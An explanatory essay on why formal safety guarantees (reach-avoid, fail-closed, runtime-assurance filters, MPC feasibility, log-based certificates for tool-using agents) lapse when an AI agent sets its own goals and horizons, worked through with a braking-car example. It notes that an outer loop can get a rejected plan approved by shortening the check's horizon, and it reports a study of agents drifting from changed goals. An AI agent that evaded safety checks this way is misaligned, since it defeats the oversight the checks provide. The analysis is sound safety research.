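# Why safety guarantees lapse when an autonomous agent sets its own goals, horizons and safe sets

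## What a reach-avoid or fail-closed guarantee promises

A safety guarantee for an autonomous system is a mathematical proof that the system will stay out of certain states. Control engineers write such proofs for aircraft, cars, robots and spacecraft, and some researchers now want to do the same for agents built on language models. The proofs come in two main forms. A reach-avoid guarantee is a proof that the system will reach a target within a time limit without entering a forbidden state on the way. A fail-closed guarantee is weaker. It requires the system to refuse any action that nobody has shown to be safe and run a fallback instead. The fallback is an action or manoeuvre, often stopping, that the proof assumes is always available and safe.

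Engineers take five things as given before starting either proof: the target, the horizon (the time limit), the allowed set (the states the system may be in), a model of the environment, and the fallback. Together these make up the specification, and the proof holds only for that specification. This restriction matters little for an autopilot, because its designers set the specification and it stays the same. Many newer agents, however, have an outer loop, a process that picks new goals, deadlines or limits while the system is running. Once the specification changes, it is unclear how much of the original proof still holds.

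### A car that must stop before a line

A car drives along a straight road towards a line at P = 100 m that it must not pass. Its position p in metres and speed v in metres per second describe it fully for this purpose, and the pair (p, v) is called its state. An action is what the controller chooses at each moment, here how hard to brake or accelerate, with braking limited to a = 4 m/s². A disturbance is a push on the system that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a slope. The environment model gives the rate at which the state changes for each state, action and disturbance. In the basic version of the car's model, position changes at the rate v, speed changes at the rate the controller picks, and there is no disturbance.

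The allowed set K contains every state with p ≤ 100, at any speed. All other states count as failures.

The allowed set K alone is a poor guide to safety. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a car two feet from a wall, traveling toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in K because it has not hit anything, but it is certain to crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because actions that break no limit now can make a later failure unavoidable.

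What matters is whether the car can still stop. Full braking brings it to rest in v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers (v/2) · (v/a) = v²/(2a) metres. No other action stops it sooner, and so the car can stay inside K for ever exactly when that distance fits into the road it has left:

p + v²/(2a) ≤ P

The states that satisfy this inequality form the safe set S(K), which control theorists also call the viability kernel of K. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a vehicle with a maximum acceleration of 1 and an obstacle at position zero. Moving the origin and replacing the 1 with a general maximum acceleration a turns their formula into this one.

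A car at p = 40 m with v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) has a stopping distance of 20²/(2 · 4) = 50 m. Its state is safe because it can stop at 90 m, 10 m before the line. If it holds its speed for another half second, it reaches p = 50 m, the last point where it can brake and still stop by 100 m. Half a second later it is at 60 m and would need until 110 m to stop. It is still 40 m short of the line and has broken no rule, but even with the brakes fully on it will cross the line at about 9 m/s.

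Allowing for disturbances shrinks the safe set. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines safety against the worst disturbance within stated bounds. Suppose the road might slope downhill steeply enough to reduce braking by 0.8 m/s². The proof must then use 3.2 m/s², which increases the stopping distance from 20 m/s to 62.5 m. That speed is no longer safe at p = 40 m (40 + 62.5 = 102.5), even if the road turns out to be flat.

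### The guarantee as one statement

Staying inside K for ever is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Liveness means that something good eventually happens. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a robot can typically stay safe by never moving, and can more easily reach its goal, at least in theory, by ignoring its limits. Either property alone tends to produce behaviour that nobody wants, which is why we ask for both.

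Write G for the target, a set of states the system should get to, and T for the horizon. A starting state carries a reach-avoid guarantee if

∃ π ∀ d ∃ τ ∈ [0, T]: x(τ) ∈ G, and x(s) ∈ K for every s ∈ [0, τ]

The guarantee is that there is a policy π, a rule that turns the current state and time into an action, which brings the system into G at some time τ no later than T and keeps it in K at every moment up to then, for every disturbance d within its bounds. The same policy has to work against all disturbances, though the arrival time may differ from one to another. The core of this definition comes from Hsu and colleagues, the worst-case disturbance from Herbert and colleagues, and the explicit horizon from *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, a paper on spacecraft docking by Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026).

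The quantifiers range over policies, disturbances and moments in time. Everything else in the statement is a constant:

- The target G. For the car, let it be standing still anywhere between 90 m and 100 m.
- The horizon T, say 5 seconds.
- The allowed set K, here p ≤ 100 m.
- The environment model. It hides in the symbol x, because the trajectory comes out of the equations of motion together with their bounds on actions and disturbances. If the real system departs significantly from its model, Hobbs and colleagues note, the guarantees derived from the model are invalid.
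- The fallback. It does not appear in the formula at all, and enters only when a controller that nobody has verified does the driving. For the car it is full braking to a standstill.

Replace any one of these and the result is a different statement. It may well be true, but nobody has proved it.

Hsu and colleagues explain that the set of states that carry the guarantee can differ from the overlap between the states from which the car can reach the target and the states from which it can stay safe forever. The overlap can include states that carry no guarantee and leave out states that do. Suppose the target is at 110 m, beyond the line. A car at rest at p = 0 can reach the target, and it can also stay behind the line forever, but it cannot do both, so the overlap includes this state even though it carries no guarantee.

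The other error matters more for a system that continues to another task. Let the target be any state between 95 m and 100 m, at any speed. Starting from p = 60 m and v = 20 m/s, which is outside the safe set, the car brakes and reaches 95 m at about 11 m/s without leaving K. The reach-avoid guarantee holds, but the car now needs 15 m to stop and has only 5 m. Hsu and colleagues consider it useful that the definition admits such states, because engineers can then express preconditions, such as keeping a vehicle out of an intersection until it is visible to cross traffic. But the guarantee covers the trip only up to the moment τ.

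### Computing it backwards from the target

The usual way to check the statement without trying policies one at a time is to use a value function V, which assigns a number to each state. A state x carries the guarantee exactly when V(x) ≤ 0.

Hsu and colleagues build V from two simpler functions. The function l(x) is zero or negative inside the target and positive outside it. The function g(x) is positive in the forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere; for the car, g could be p − 100. A trajectory's score is the larger of the value of l on arrival and the highest value of g along the way, and V(x) is the lowest score that any choice of actions and arrival time can achieve from x. Because the score keeps the highest value of g, a single visit to a forbidden state makes it positive, and reaching the target later cannot bring it back to zero or below.

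In discrete time V satisfies a recursion, where x⁺ is the state one time step later under action u:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u of V(x⁺) } }

The value is zero or less only if the system is already in the target, which makes l(x) zero or less, or some action leads to a next state whose own value is zero or less. The outer maximum makes the value positive whenever the present state is forbidden, even if one of these conditions holds. If the model includes disturbances, the innermost term also takes the maximum over d, so the action has to work against the worst case.

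The computation starts at the end. With no time left, V is just max{g, l}, so only allowed states already inside the target qualify. One pass of the recursion adds the states from which a single step leads there. The next pass adds the states one step further out, and so on until the passes have used up the horizon T. For the car, with one-second steps and full braking all the way, the backward sweep looks like this:

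| Seconds before standstill | Speed (m/s) | Positions that work (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 to 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 88 to 98 |
| 2 | 8 | 82 to 92 |
| 3 | 12 | 72 to 82 |
| 4 | 16 | 58 to 68 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 to 50 |

The upper edge is again the safe-set formula, 100 − v²/8, and only the lower edge depends on the horizon. At 20 m/s, a car with six seconds can coast for one second before braking (ignoring the accelerator), so it can succeed from any position between 20 m and 50 m. With four seconds, no position works, because the car cannot stop from that speed in time.

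This is easy with two state variables, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Thorup and colleagues put the practical limit at five or six. Their docking spacecraft needs 13, so they train a neural network to approximate V. Training takes about 28 hours and covers only one goal set, one failure set and a horizon of 10 seconds.

A learned value function is also not yet a proof. The exact version of the learning method in Hsu and colleagues errs only by marking too few states as good, but the neural version loses that property. In their tests, the neural version's false-success rate (predicting a safe arrival where the learned policy then failed) was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. To correct for this, they simulate the policy forward from the current state and rely on it only if the simulated run succeeds. In the car tests,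 this reduced false successes to zero by construction, but the check is only as reliable as the simulator. The certificate is the object that carries the proof, whether that is a value function on a grid or a bound on the risk.

### Filters, fallbacks and failing closed

The safe set can also be used to guard a controller that nobody has verified. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisor that continuously monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Some researchers call it a shield. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) splits it into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces the unsafe ones. The least restrictive design accepts every command in the interior of the safe set and hands over to a safety controller at the boundary. Another family, built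 on control barrier functions, limits how fast the system may approach the boundary and changes the proposed command as little as possible. *Human-AI Safety* extends the idea beyond vehicles with a hypothetical filter on a dialogue system, which amends an utterance to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Suppose the car's filter checks every half second whether the proposed action would take the state outside S(K). At p = 40 m and v = 20 m/s, the planner proposes to hold speed. This would bring the car to p = 50 m, where position plus stopping distance is 100 m, so the filter allows it. The planner then proposes to hold speed again, which would lead to p = 60 m and a sum of 110 m, so the filter substitutes full braking. This brings the car to p = 59.5 m and v = 18 m/s, where the stopping distance is 40.5 m and the sum is still 100 m. From here the car stays on the boundary of the safe set until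 it stops at the line.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of states recoverable if it contains no forbidden state and the safety controller never leads out of it. If the system starts inside such a set, it is still inside after one step, because either the filter has checked that the untrusted action ends inside the set, or the safety controller acts and keeps the system inside by definition. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the system stays in the set forever.

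A more natural-looking design lacks this property. It simulates the untrusted controller for a few seconds and intervenes only if the simulation reaches a forbidden state. With a one-second lookahead, a car travelling at 20 m/s may continue until it is 20 m from the line, but it needs 50 m to stop. A lookahead of 2.5 seconds is enough at that speed, but at 30 m/s the car needs 3.75 seconds, so any fixed lookahead is too short at some speed. Miller and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a three-state system, where the untrusted action leads to a permitted state from which every action ends in failure. A longer lookahead does not solve the problem, because the path to failure can always be made longer. They also found that filters of this type commonly violated safety in their simulations of vehicles following a leader.

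The recoverable set depends on the fallback. With full braking it coincides with S(K), because nothing stops the car faster. If the engineers had chosen a fallback of 2 m/s² to be gentler on the passengers, stopping from 20 m/s would take 100 m, and the car at p = 40 m would be outside the recoverable set although it is well inside S(K). Where no formula for the set exists, Hobbs and colleagues describe simulating the fallback from the current state. If the simulated run stays in K and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe for ever, the current state is safe for ever too. Such regions are often easy to find. Examples include a parked car, an aeroplane on a clear loiter circle and a spacecraft on a collision-free orbit.

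Runtime assurance is the arrangement in which a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one in this way. Hobbs and colleagues open with a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot, but the mechanism works the same way with a neural network. It keeps the system safe whatever the untrusted controller outputs, so engineers can replace that controller with a newer one without repeating the safety proof.

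This property is strong, but it is easy to read too much into it. The proof covers every possible controller for one specification and does not apply if that specification is replaced.

A fail-closed system also blocks an action when the safety check produces no answer, which may happen because sensor data is stale or the computation misses its deadline. *Physical AI* lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions and a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements. Help Net Security's *Cynative* (2026) describes a software example, an open-source agent that searches a company's cloud accounts for security holes and by default may only read. Before each call, the agent looks up what the action does and denies anything it cannot match to an action the read-only policy grants. According to co-founder Shaked Zin, the worst outcome when a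 cloud provider introduces a new action is that the agent refuses a harmless read for a while, not that it lets a write through.

In that setting, refusing a command is itself the fallback, because an agent that does nothing leaves the cloud account as it was. A car that ignores a command at 20 m/s keeps moving, so its fallback has to be an action, and someone must have shown that the action is available from every state in which the filter might have to use it. A fail-closed guarantee also doesn't include liveness, so a car that brakes to a halt at 50 m and stays there satisfies it in full.

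### The outer loop

Everything so far concerns the inner loop, the controller or agent that carries out a given task, action by action. The outer loop is the process that chooses or changes the inner loop's task, horizon, limits or environment. For the car, it might be a dispatcher who sends a new stopping point every few minutes, or a program that does the same job. Even if the inner loop performs each task perfectly and the filter is correct for each specification, safety still depends on the car's position and speed at the handover, when one specification replaces another.

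Deployed agents already have outer loops made of software. OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, look for ways to help before the user asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes a dot that notices a television the user bought has become cheaper, checks the shop's price policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A dot with no task does research in the background with read-only access, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. Agent teams divide up work over longer periods. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an engineer asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code around the clock for eight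 days.

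## What happens to the guarantee when the goal changes

Even if the dispatcher changes only the car's target and leaves the line, the brakes, the road and the time limit as they were, the old proof does not cover the new target. An engineer could prove the new task separately, but that proof would cover only certain starting states, and the old guarantee does not ensure that the car will be in one of them when the new task begins.

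### Protection ends on arrival

The target is again any state between 95 m and 100 m, at any speed, and the guarantee ends when the car arrives. A car that enters the target in time at p = 95 m and v = 10 m/s has met its specification. Even if it then brakes fully, it crosses the 100 m line about 0.56 seconds later at 7.7 m/s and stops at 107.5 m.

Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, point out that the system may leave the target, the allowed set or both after it arrives. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, still use the convention that the guarantee ends on arrival, for robots that switch between discrete modes of movement. This does little harm for a single task, since whoever writes the target can require the system to be stationary when it arrives. An outer loop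 that generates many targets may omit that requirement.

The repair is to count a target state only if the car can stay behind the line from there. In other words, the target has to lie inside the safe set S(K). For the car this means

p + v²/8 ≤ 100, or v ≤ √(8 · (100 − p))

At p = 95 m the limit is √40, about 6.3 m/s. At 98 m it is 4 m/s, and at the line it is zero.

The same repair works for systems that have no such formula. Let V_S be the value function of the pure safety problem, which is zero or negative exactly in the safe set. For the car, V_S is p + v²/8 − 100, the number of metres by which it would overshoot the line under full braking. The repair replaces the target function l with max{l, V_S} and solves the reach-avoid problem as before. The state at 95 m and 10 m/s now has a value of 7.5, so it no longer counts as an arrival. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) prove in *Exact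 Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that a substitution of this kind identifies exactly the states from which the system can reach the target and obey its constraints both before and after arrival, even against the worst disturbance. Their version requires safety only until the horizon T. It would still accept the car at 10 m/s if T ran out within 0.56 seconds of arrival, so S(K), which has no time limit, is better for a system that keeps running.

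Repairing the target rules out many starting states. With the old target, a car at 60 m qualified at any speed, because it passes 95 m before it passes 100 m. With the repaired target, it qualifies only at speeds up to √(8 · 40), or 17.9 m/s. Every state that still qualifies is in the safe set, since the car can stay in K until it reaches the target and forever afterwards.

Li and colleagues go further with what they call stabilize-avoid. The system must obey its constraints for all time and, after reaching the target, settle into a part of the target where it can remain despite disturbances. That suits a car on its last errand, but a car expected to receive another order must be able to leave the target again, so the weaker repair seems right for it.

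### The next task starts where the last one ended

A car can stay behind the line and still be unable to complete its next task. Suppose the dispatcher first orders it to reach a point between 50 m and 60 m, in any state from which it can still stop by the line. The dispatcher then orders it to stop in a bay between 70 m and 80 m. The car has no reverse gear, so it cannot return to the bay if it overshoots.

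Both tasks have proofs. Starting from p = 0 at 20 m/s, the car holds its speed and reaches 50 m after 2.5 seconds. Its stopping distance is 50 m, which just fits, so this is a valid arrival even under the repaired definition. The second task is provable from 50 m at any speed up to about 15.5 m/s, given enough time, because the car can then stop by 80 m. The two tasks fail in sequence because the car arrives at 50 m doing 20 m/s, cannot stop before 100 m, and drives past the bay.

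Write G₁ for the first target and R₂ for the set of states that carry the reach-avoid guarantee for the second task. The two proofs join up if

G₁ ⊆ R₂

This chaining condition fails here because G₁ contains the state (50 m, 20 m/s) and R₂ does not. The remedy is to shrink the first target to the states it shares with R₂ and prove the first task again. A car starting at 0 m and 20 m/s can meet the stricter target by braking from 30 m onwards, which brings it to 50 m at 15.5 m/s and to a stop at 80 m. The controller could have braked this way under the original target, but the first proof did not require it.

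In this example the car misses its bay but does not cross the line, because its first target lay inside the safe set and the line did not move. If the second order also moves the line to 80 m, the car crosses the new line at 12.6 m/s after the same handover. The chaining condition then matters for safety as well as liveness.

Roboticists have long built behaviour by chaining controllers. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, in *Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, chained controllers for a robot that juggles and balances a ball on a paddle. The combined controller works from any state that one of its component controllers can handle. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, work backwards to find the states from which a system can complete an ordered list of tasks. They find the states from which the last task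 can succeed, intersect them with the target of the previous task, find the states that can reach this intersection, and repeat until they get to the first task. One certificate can therefore cover the whole list if it is known in advance.

Chen and colleagues present the result as exactly the set of states from which the whole sequence can succeed. Hirsch and colleagues show that a disturbance can break this equality when the constraints become stricter after the first arrival. In their counter-example, a point drifts along a line at a speed between −1 and 1 that the disturbance alone chooses. The point can complete its first task in an early time window or a late one. If it completes the task early, it must then avoid an obstacle, which the disturbance might push it into. A steady upward push makes the point miss the late window, but any push strong enough to do that also carries it clear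 of the obstacle, so one of the two windows always turns out to work.

The backward computation rejects this starting state even though the point succeeds every time, because at the early window nobody can yet tell whether that arrival should count. The rejection seems correct for an outer loop, which has to declare the handover when it happens, not in hindsight. In general, the computation may reject states that would have succeeded, but it does not accept states that can fail.

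A more serious limitation is that the chaining condition requires knowing the second goal before the first task begins. If the dispatcher chooses the bay only after the car reaches 50 m, there is no R₂ to intersect with when the first task begins. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) partly addresses this with a controller that keeps at least a chosen number of targets from a known list within reach at all times, though it does not help with unlisted goals. For example, a car that might be sent to the bay at 70 m to 80 m or to another at 90 m to 100 m would keep p + v²/8 at or below 80 until it learns which.

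The car's state at the handover is a position and a speed, but a language-model agent also carries its context, the record of instructions, messages and actions so far, which can affect how it takes up the next goal. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 study, tested this directly by instructing agents to minimise emissions during a first phase and switch to maximising profit once a threshold had passed. Most of the models drifted from the active goal, often in both phases. The newer ones consistently recognised that the goal had changed but still did not pursue it properly. In a separate test that reversed the goal, GPT and Gemini models kept to the new goal much better than Qwen and Claude models did. These were models of the GPT-5.1 generation, and current ones may do better. Still, a reach-avoid set for such an agent would have to cover contexts as well as outside conditions, and it is hard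 to see how anyone would compute one.

### Switching too often

Frequent changes can cause trouble even if the system could handle each one alone. Control theorists call a system stable if it returns to its resting point after a push. A system that switches among several controllers can grow without bound even if each controller would keep it stable on its own. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) proves that this cannot happen in linear systems if the switches are rare enough on average. The condition allows at most N₀ + T/τ switches in any period of length T, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ leaves room for an occasional burst.

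The explanation uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and shrinks while the controller works. Each controller, or mode, has its own V, so V may be larger after a switch even though the state is the same. If each switch comes before V has shrunk enough to offset the previous increase, the bound on V grows from switch to switch.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents inside control loops. It defines agency as the authority to change parts of the control architecture at run time, and distinguishes it from autonomy, the ability to act without outside help under a fixed architecture. An autopilot can be fully autonomous and have no agency. The paper's hierarchy has five levels, each including the powers of those below it.

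| Level | What the agent may change while running | Kind of system this produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | Its controller's parameters and its own memory | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which ready-made controller, tool or goal is active | Switched |
| 4 | How modules such as estimators and planners connect | Hybrid: continuous motion with structural jumps |
| 5 | The goals themselves and the design of the controller | Hybrid, with a design that also evolves |

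A dispatcher program is at level 3 if it picks stopping points from a fixed list, and at level 5 if it makes up new ones. The goal appears in the equations as a variable ζ(t), which the agent computes, after some delay, from its observations, memory, tool outputs and the messages it receives. The goal, which was a constant in the reach-avoid formula, thus becomes part of the system that engineers have to analyse.

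Their first theorem covers an agent that adapts its parameters and also switches between modes. The state converges to the resting point if

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

- τ is the average dwell time between switches.
- ν is the largest factor by which V can jump at a switch.
- γ is the rate at which V decays while the agent stays in one mode and keeps its parameters fixed.
- ρ is the greatest speed at which the agent adapts its parameters.
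- L measures how strongly V reacts to that adaptation.

Adaptation can reduce the decay rate of V from γ to γ − Lρ, which must remain positive. V then shrinks by a factor of at least e^((γ − Lρ)τ) over one dwell time τ and grows by a factor of at most ν at the switch. V therefore decreases overall if ν < e^((γ − Lρ)τ), and taking logarithms gives the condition τ > ln ν/(γ − Lρ).

In the simulated example, γ = 0.609 per second, ν = 2.2 and L = 0.8. Without adaptation, the threshold is ln 2.2 / 0.609, or about 1.3 seconds. The bound on V grows by 20% per switch if the agent switches every second, and shrinks by 35% per switch if it switches every two seconds. Adaptation raises the threshold to 1.6 seconds at ρ = 0.15 and to 3.8 seconds at ρ = 0.5. When ρ is about 0.76 or higher, the theorem gives no guarantee at any switching rate.

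Eslami and Yu simulated a system with two state variables and two stable modes to find how quickly it could switch between them before becoming unstable. They predicted that a switching interval of 1.30 seconds would be long enough for stability, and they report an observed boundary near 1.2 seconds. The two are consistent because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so somewhat faster switching may also be stable. However, a caption in the same paper puts the boundary near 1.35 seconds. If that figure is right, the predicted interval was too short, which would suggest that the estimated constants were slightly too favourable.

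An engineer can enforce a dwell time with hysteresis. The agent computes a score that is positive when one mode is better and negative when the other is. It switches to the first mode only when the score rises above h, and to the second only when it falls below −h, so the score must change by at least 2h between switches. If it can change by no more than M per second, the switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. A value of τ that is long enough as the minimum time between switches can be too short as the average time. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give an example of this in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

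The second theorem puts all the agent's powers into one inequality, which Eslami and Yu call a stability budget:

γ > Lρ + L_d η + β τ̄ + ln ν_σ / τ_σ + ln ν_c / τ_c

The left side is the decay rate that the controllers provide, and each term on the right reduces it. Lρ is the reduction from adapting parameters, as before. L_d η is the reduction from revising goals and designs, where η is the maximum speed of revision and L_d is the sensitivity of V to it. The third term accounts for delay, where τ̄ is the total time lost to sensing, reasoning, tool calls and replanning, and β is the reduction per second of delay. The last two terms account for switching controllers and rearranging modules. An agent that reasons for longer must therefore switch less often, and one that revises its goals quickly leaves less of the decay rate for the other terms.

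In the stable test, the agent adapted at ρ = 0.15, switched every 4 seconds and had a delay of 0.03 seconds. This left a margin of 0.217, and the state converged. In the unstable test, it adapted at ρ = 3.5, switched every 0.4 seconds and had a delay of 0.20 seconds. The margin was −4.662, and the state diverged. The two tests are too far apart to show much about where the combined boundary lies, since adaptation alone used more than four times the whole budget in the unstable one. Neither test included the term for revising goals.

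### Stable is not the same as safe

A system can be stable without being safe, because stability concerns where the system ends up and a safety guarantee covers every state along the way. For example, a car with a reverse gear could cross the line by swinging out to 102 m, then back up and settle at 98 m. The theorems allow this because they bound the distance from the resting point by a constant times a decaying exponential, and the constant can be larger than 1. To rule out the excursion, an engineer would need a safe set that the system stays inside in every mode, and such a set would hold at any switching rate.

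The theorems also fit changing goals less well than the hierarchy suggests. The first assumes that every mode has the same resting point, but giving the car a new stopping point changes its resting point. The second includes the goal among the quantities that V measures and concludes that they all converge, so it describes an agent whose goal settles to a fixed value, not one whose dispatcher sends new stopping points all day.

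Veer and Poulakakis (2018), in *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances*, treat the case in which the resting points differ, motivated by legged robots that switch between gaits. They prove that if switching is slow enough, the state ends up in a bounded region around all the resting points. The region does not shrink to a point even without disturbances, and the state can start inside it, leave and return before it stays for good. If the dispatcher alternates a reversible car's stop between 50 m and 90 m, slow switching alone does not ensure that this region and any excursions from it lie behind the line at 100 m, so someone still has to check.

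Eslami and Yu acknowledge that bounds on L, L_d and the effects of delay may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions, and their analysis sets ambiguity in the agent's instructions to zero. In their example, β is 2.5, so a total delay of 0.24 seconds alone uses up the entire budget, and a language model that reasons before choosing a goal usually takes longer than that. If several agents share the work, one may control the adaptation rate, another the switching and a third the goals, in which case no single agent can check the inequality.

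## What happens when the agent sets the horizon or runs task after task

A fixed lookahead can be too short for the car's speed, and this matters more once the outer loop sets the horizon. At p = 88 m and v = 10 m/s, a one-second plan to hold speed ends at 98 m and breaks no rule, but the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so it will reach 100.5 m even if it brakes fully from the start.

Replanning every second does not help. Under full braking, the car reaches 96 m after one second, at 6 m/s, and exactly 100 m after two seconds, at 2 m/s. Both one-second plans are acceptable, but there is no acceptable third plan, because every action now takes the car over the line.

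Whoever sets the horizon therefore also determines whether a plan passes the safety check. From 88 m, a three-second check rejects every plan, a two-second check accepts full braking, and a one-second check accepts even constant speed. An outer loop that controls the horizon can get a rejected plan approved by shortening the horizon, without making the car any safer.

### Plans that always leave another plan

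Control engineers know this problem from model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. The scheme is recursively feasible if having a plan at the first step guarantees having one at every later step. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes the standard way to ensure this, by making every plan end in a control-invariant set. From any state in such a set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. For the car, S(K) is such a set.

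The proof builds the next plan from the current one. It drops the first action, which the controller has just carried out, and keeps the rest. Because the old plan ended in the terminal set, some action keeps the system in that set for one more step, and the proof adds that action at the end. The new plan is as long as the old one, breaks no limits and also ends in the terminal set. The controller therefore always has at least this plan, though it can look for a better one.

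The car's terminal condition requires p + v²/8 ≤ 100 at the end of each plan. From 88 m and 10 m/s, one second of full braking ends at 96 m and 6 m/s, where the sum is 100.5, so the check now rejects the plan. From 87.5 m, the sum is exactly 100 and the plan passes. A ten-second horizon would give the same two results. With S(K) as the terminal set, the outer loop's choice of horizon affects the quality of the plans but not their safety.

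For most nonlinear systems nobody can compute S(K) exactly, so engineers settle for a smaller terminal set, such as standstill. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) notes that this choice can drastically reduce the states from which the controller works. It also means that whether a valid plan exists depends on the horizon again. A one-second plan that must end at standstill exists only at speeds up to 4 m/s. A car at 20 m/s needs five seconds, so an agent that shortens its horizon from five seconds to four at that speed has no valid plan left.

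In *gatekeeper*, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) build a safety check that lets a robot finish its old plan when it has no safe new one. Like some runtime-assurance filters, the check simulates the fallback, but from a later point on the planner's proposed path. It commits to the path to that point plus the fallback only if the whole trajectory is safe and ends where the fallback can keep the robot safe forever. If no new proposal passes, the robot follows the last committed trajectory to its end. In their example, a drone traces the edge of a wildfire, and its fallback is to fly away from the fire faster than the fire can spread. A badly chosen horizon therefore keeps the agent from adopting new plans but doesn't make it unsafe.

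Terminal conditions protect the system only if the terminal set is invariant. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, a 2024 paper, compares three versions of a controller for a simulated vehicle. The controller always found a feasible plan when its terminal set was invariant under every vehicle model the design allowed for. It failed to find one six times when the set was invariant only under the nominal model, and three times when it had no terminal set. These counts are small, but they don't suggest that a nearly correct set is better than none.

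Lunardi and colleagues propose a fallback for planners that rely on an approximate safe set. When the planner fails, one processor follows the last valid plan to its end while a second computes a route from that endpoint to a standstill. Their proof assumes that the second processor takes no longer than the horizon minus one step, so an agent that shortens its horizon also has less time to compute its fallback.

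Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, drop the terminal condition and weight the cost of the last part of the plan by λ, which penalizes ending far from the resting point. They prove recursive feasibility for starting states whose optimal cost is at most Nd + λβ, where N is the number of steps before the weighted part, d is the least cost per step outside a neighbourhood of the resting point, and β sets the size of that neighbourhood. The bound depends on the horizon, and d and β depend on the resting point, so a new horizon or target requires a new region of starting states.

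### A certificate for tool calls

Nobody can write down equations of motion for a system like a company's file server, so *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds a certificate from the agent's logs. The certificate bounds the probability that an agent does something irreversibly harmful, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, within T tool calls.

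The first step is to define a state. A language model's natural state is its whole transcript, which has no fixed size. Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of predicates, yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses for the application, such as whether the agent may write files, whether it is inside a protected directory, and whether an irreversible call has already gone through. Ten predicates give at most 1,024 states. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a human.

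The method rests on four assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the rest of the transcript adds no information about it. (Probability theorists call this the Markov property.)
- Harm is permanent, so a system that enters an unsafe state never leaves it.
- HALT leads to a safe end from every state that is not already unsafe, which is not true of every environment.
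- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it.

The filter is a table that lists the permitted actions for each state, always including HALT. If the table and the true probabilities P were both known, a backward sweep like the one for the car would give the risk. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k calls from state s. V₀ is 1 in the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For every other live state,

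V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the car's recursion the controller picked the best action. Here it picks the worst one, because Baheri and Wei want a bound that still holds if the language model behaves as badly as the filter allows.

The true probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei next estimate them from logs. For each pair of state and action, the estimate is the share of logged visits that led to each outcome. If an agent stops using a tool after the tool first fails, for example, the number of visits depends on the outcomes, and the usual error bounds for a fixed sample size do not apply. To avoid this problem, Baheri and Wei choose a number n₀ for each pair before they look at any data, and use exactly the first n₀ visits. If a pair has fewer visits, they assume nothing about it except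 which outcomes are possible.

Around each estimate they draw a confidence set, which contains every distribution over the possible outcomes whose total difference from the estimate is at most

√( (2/n₀) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) )

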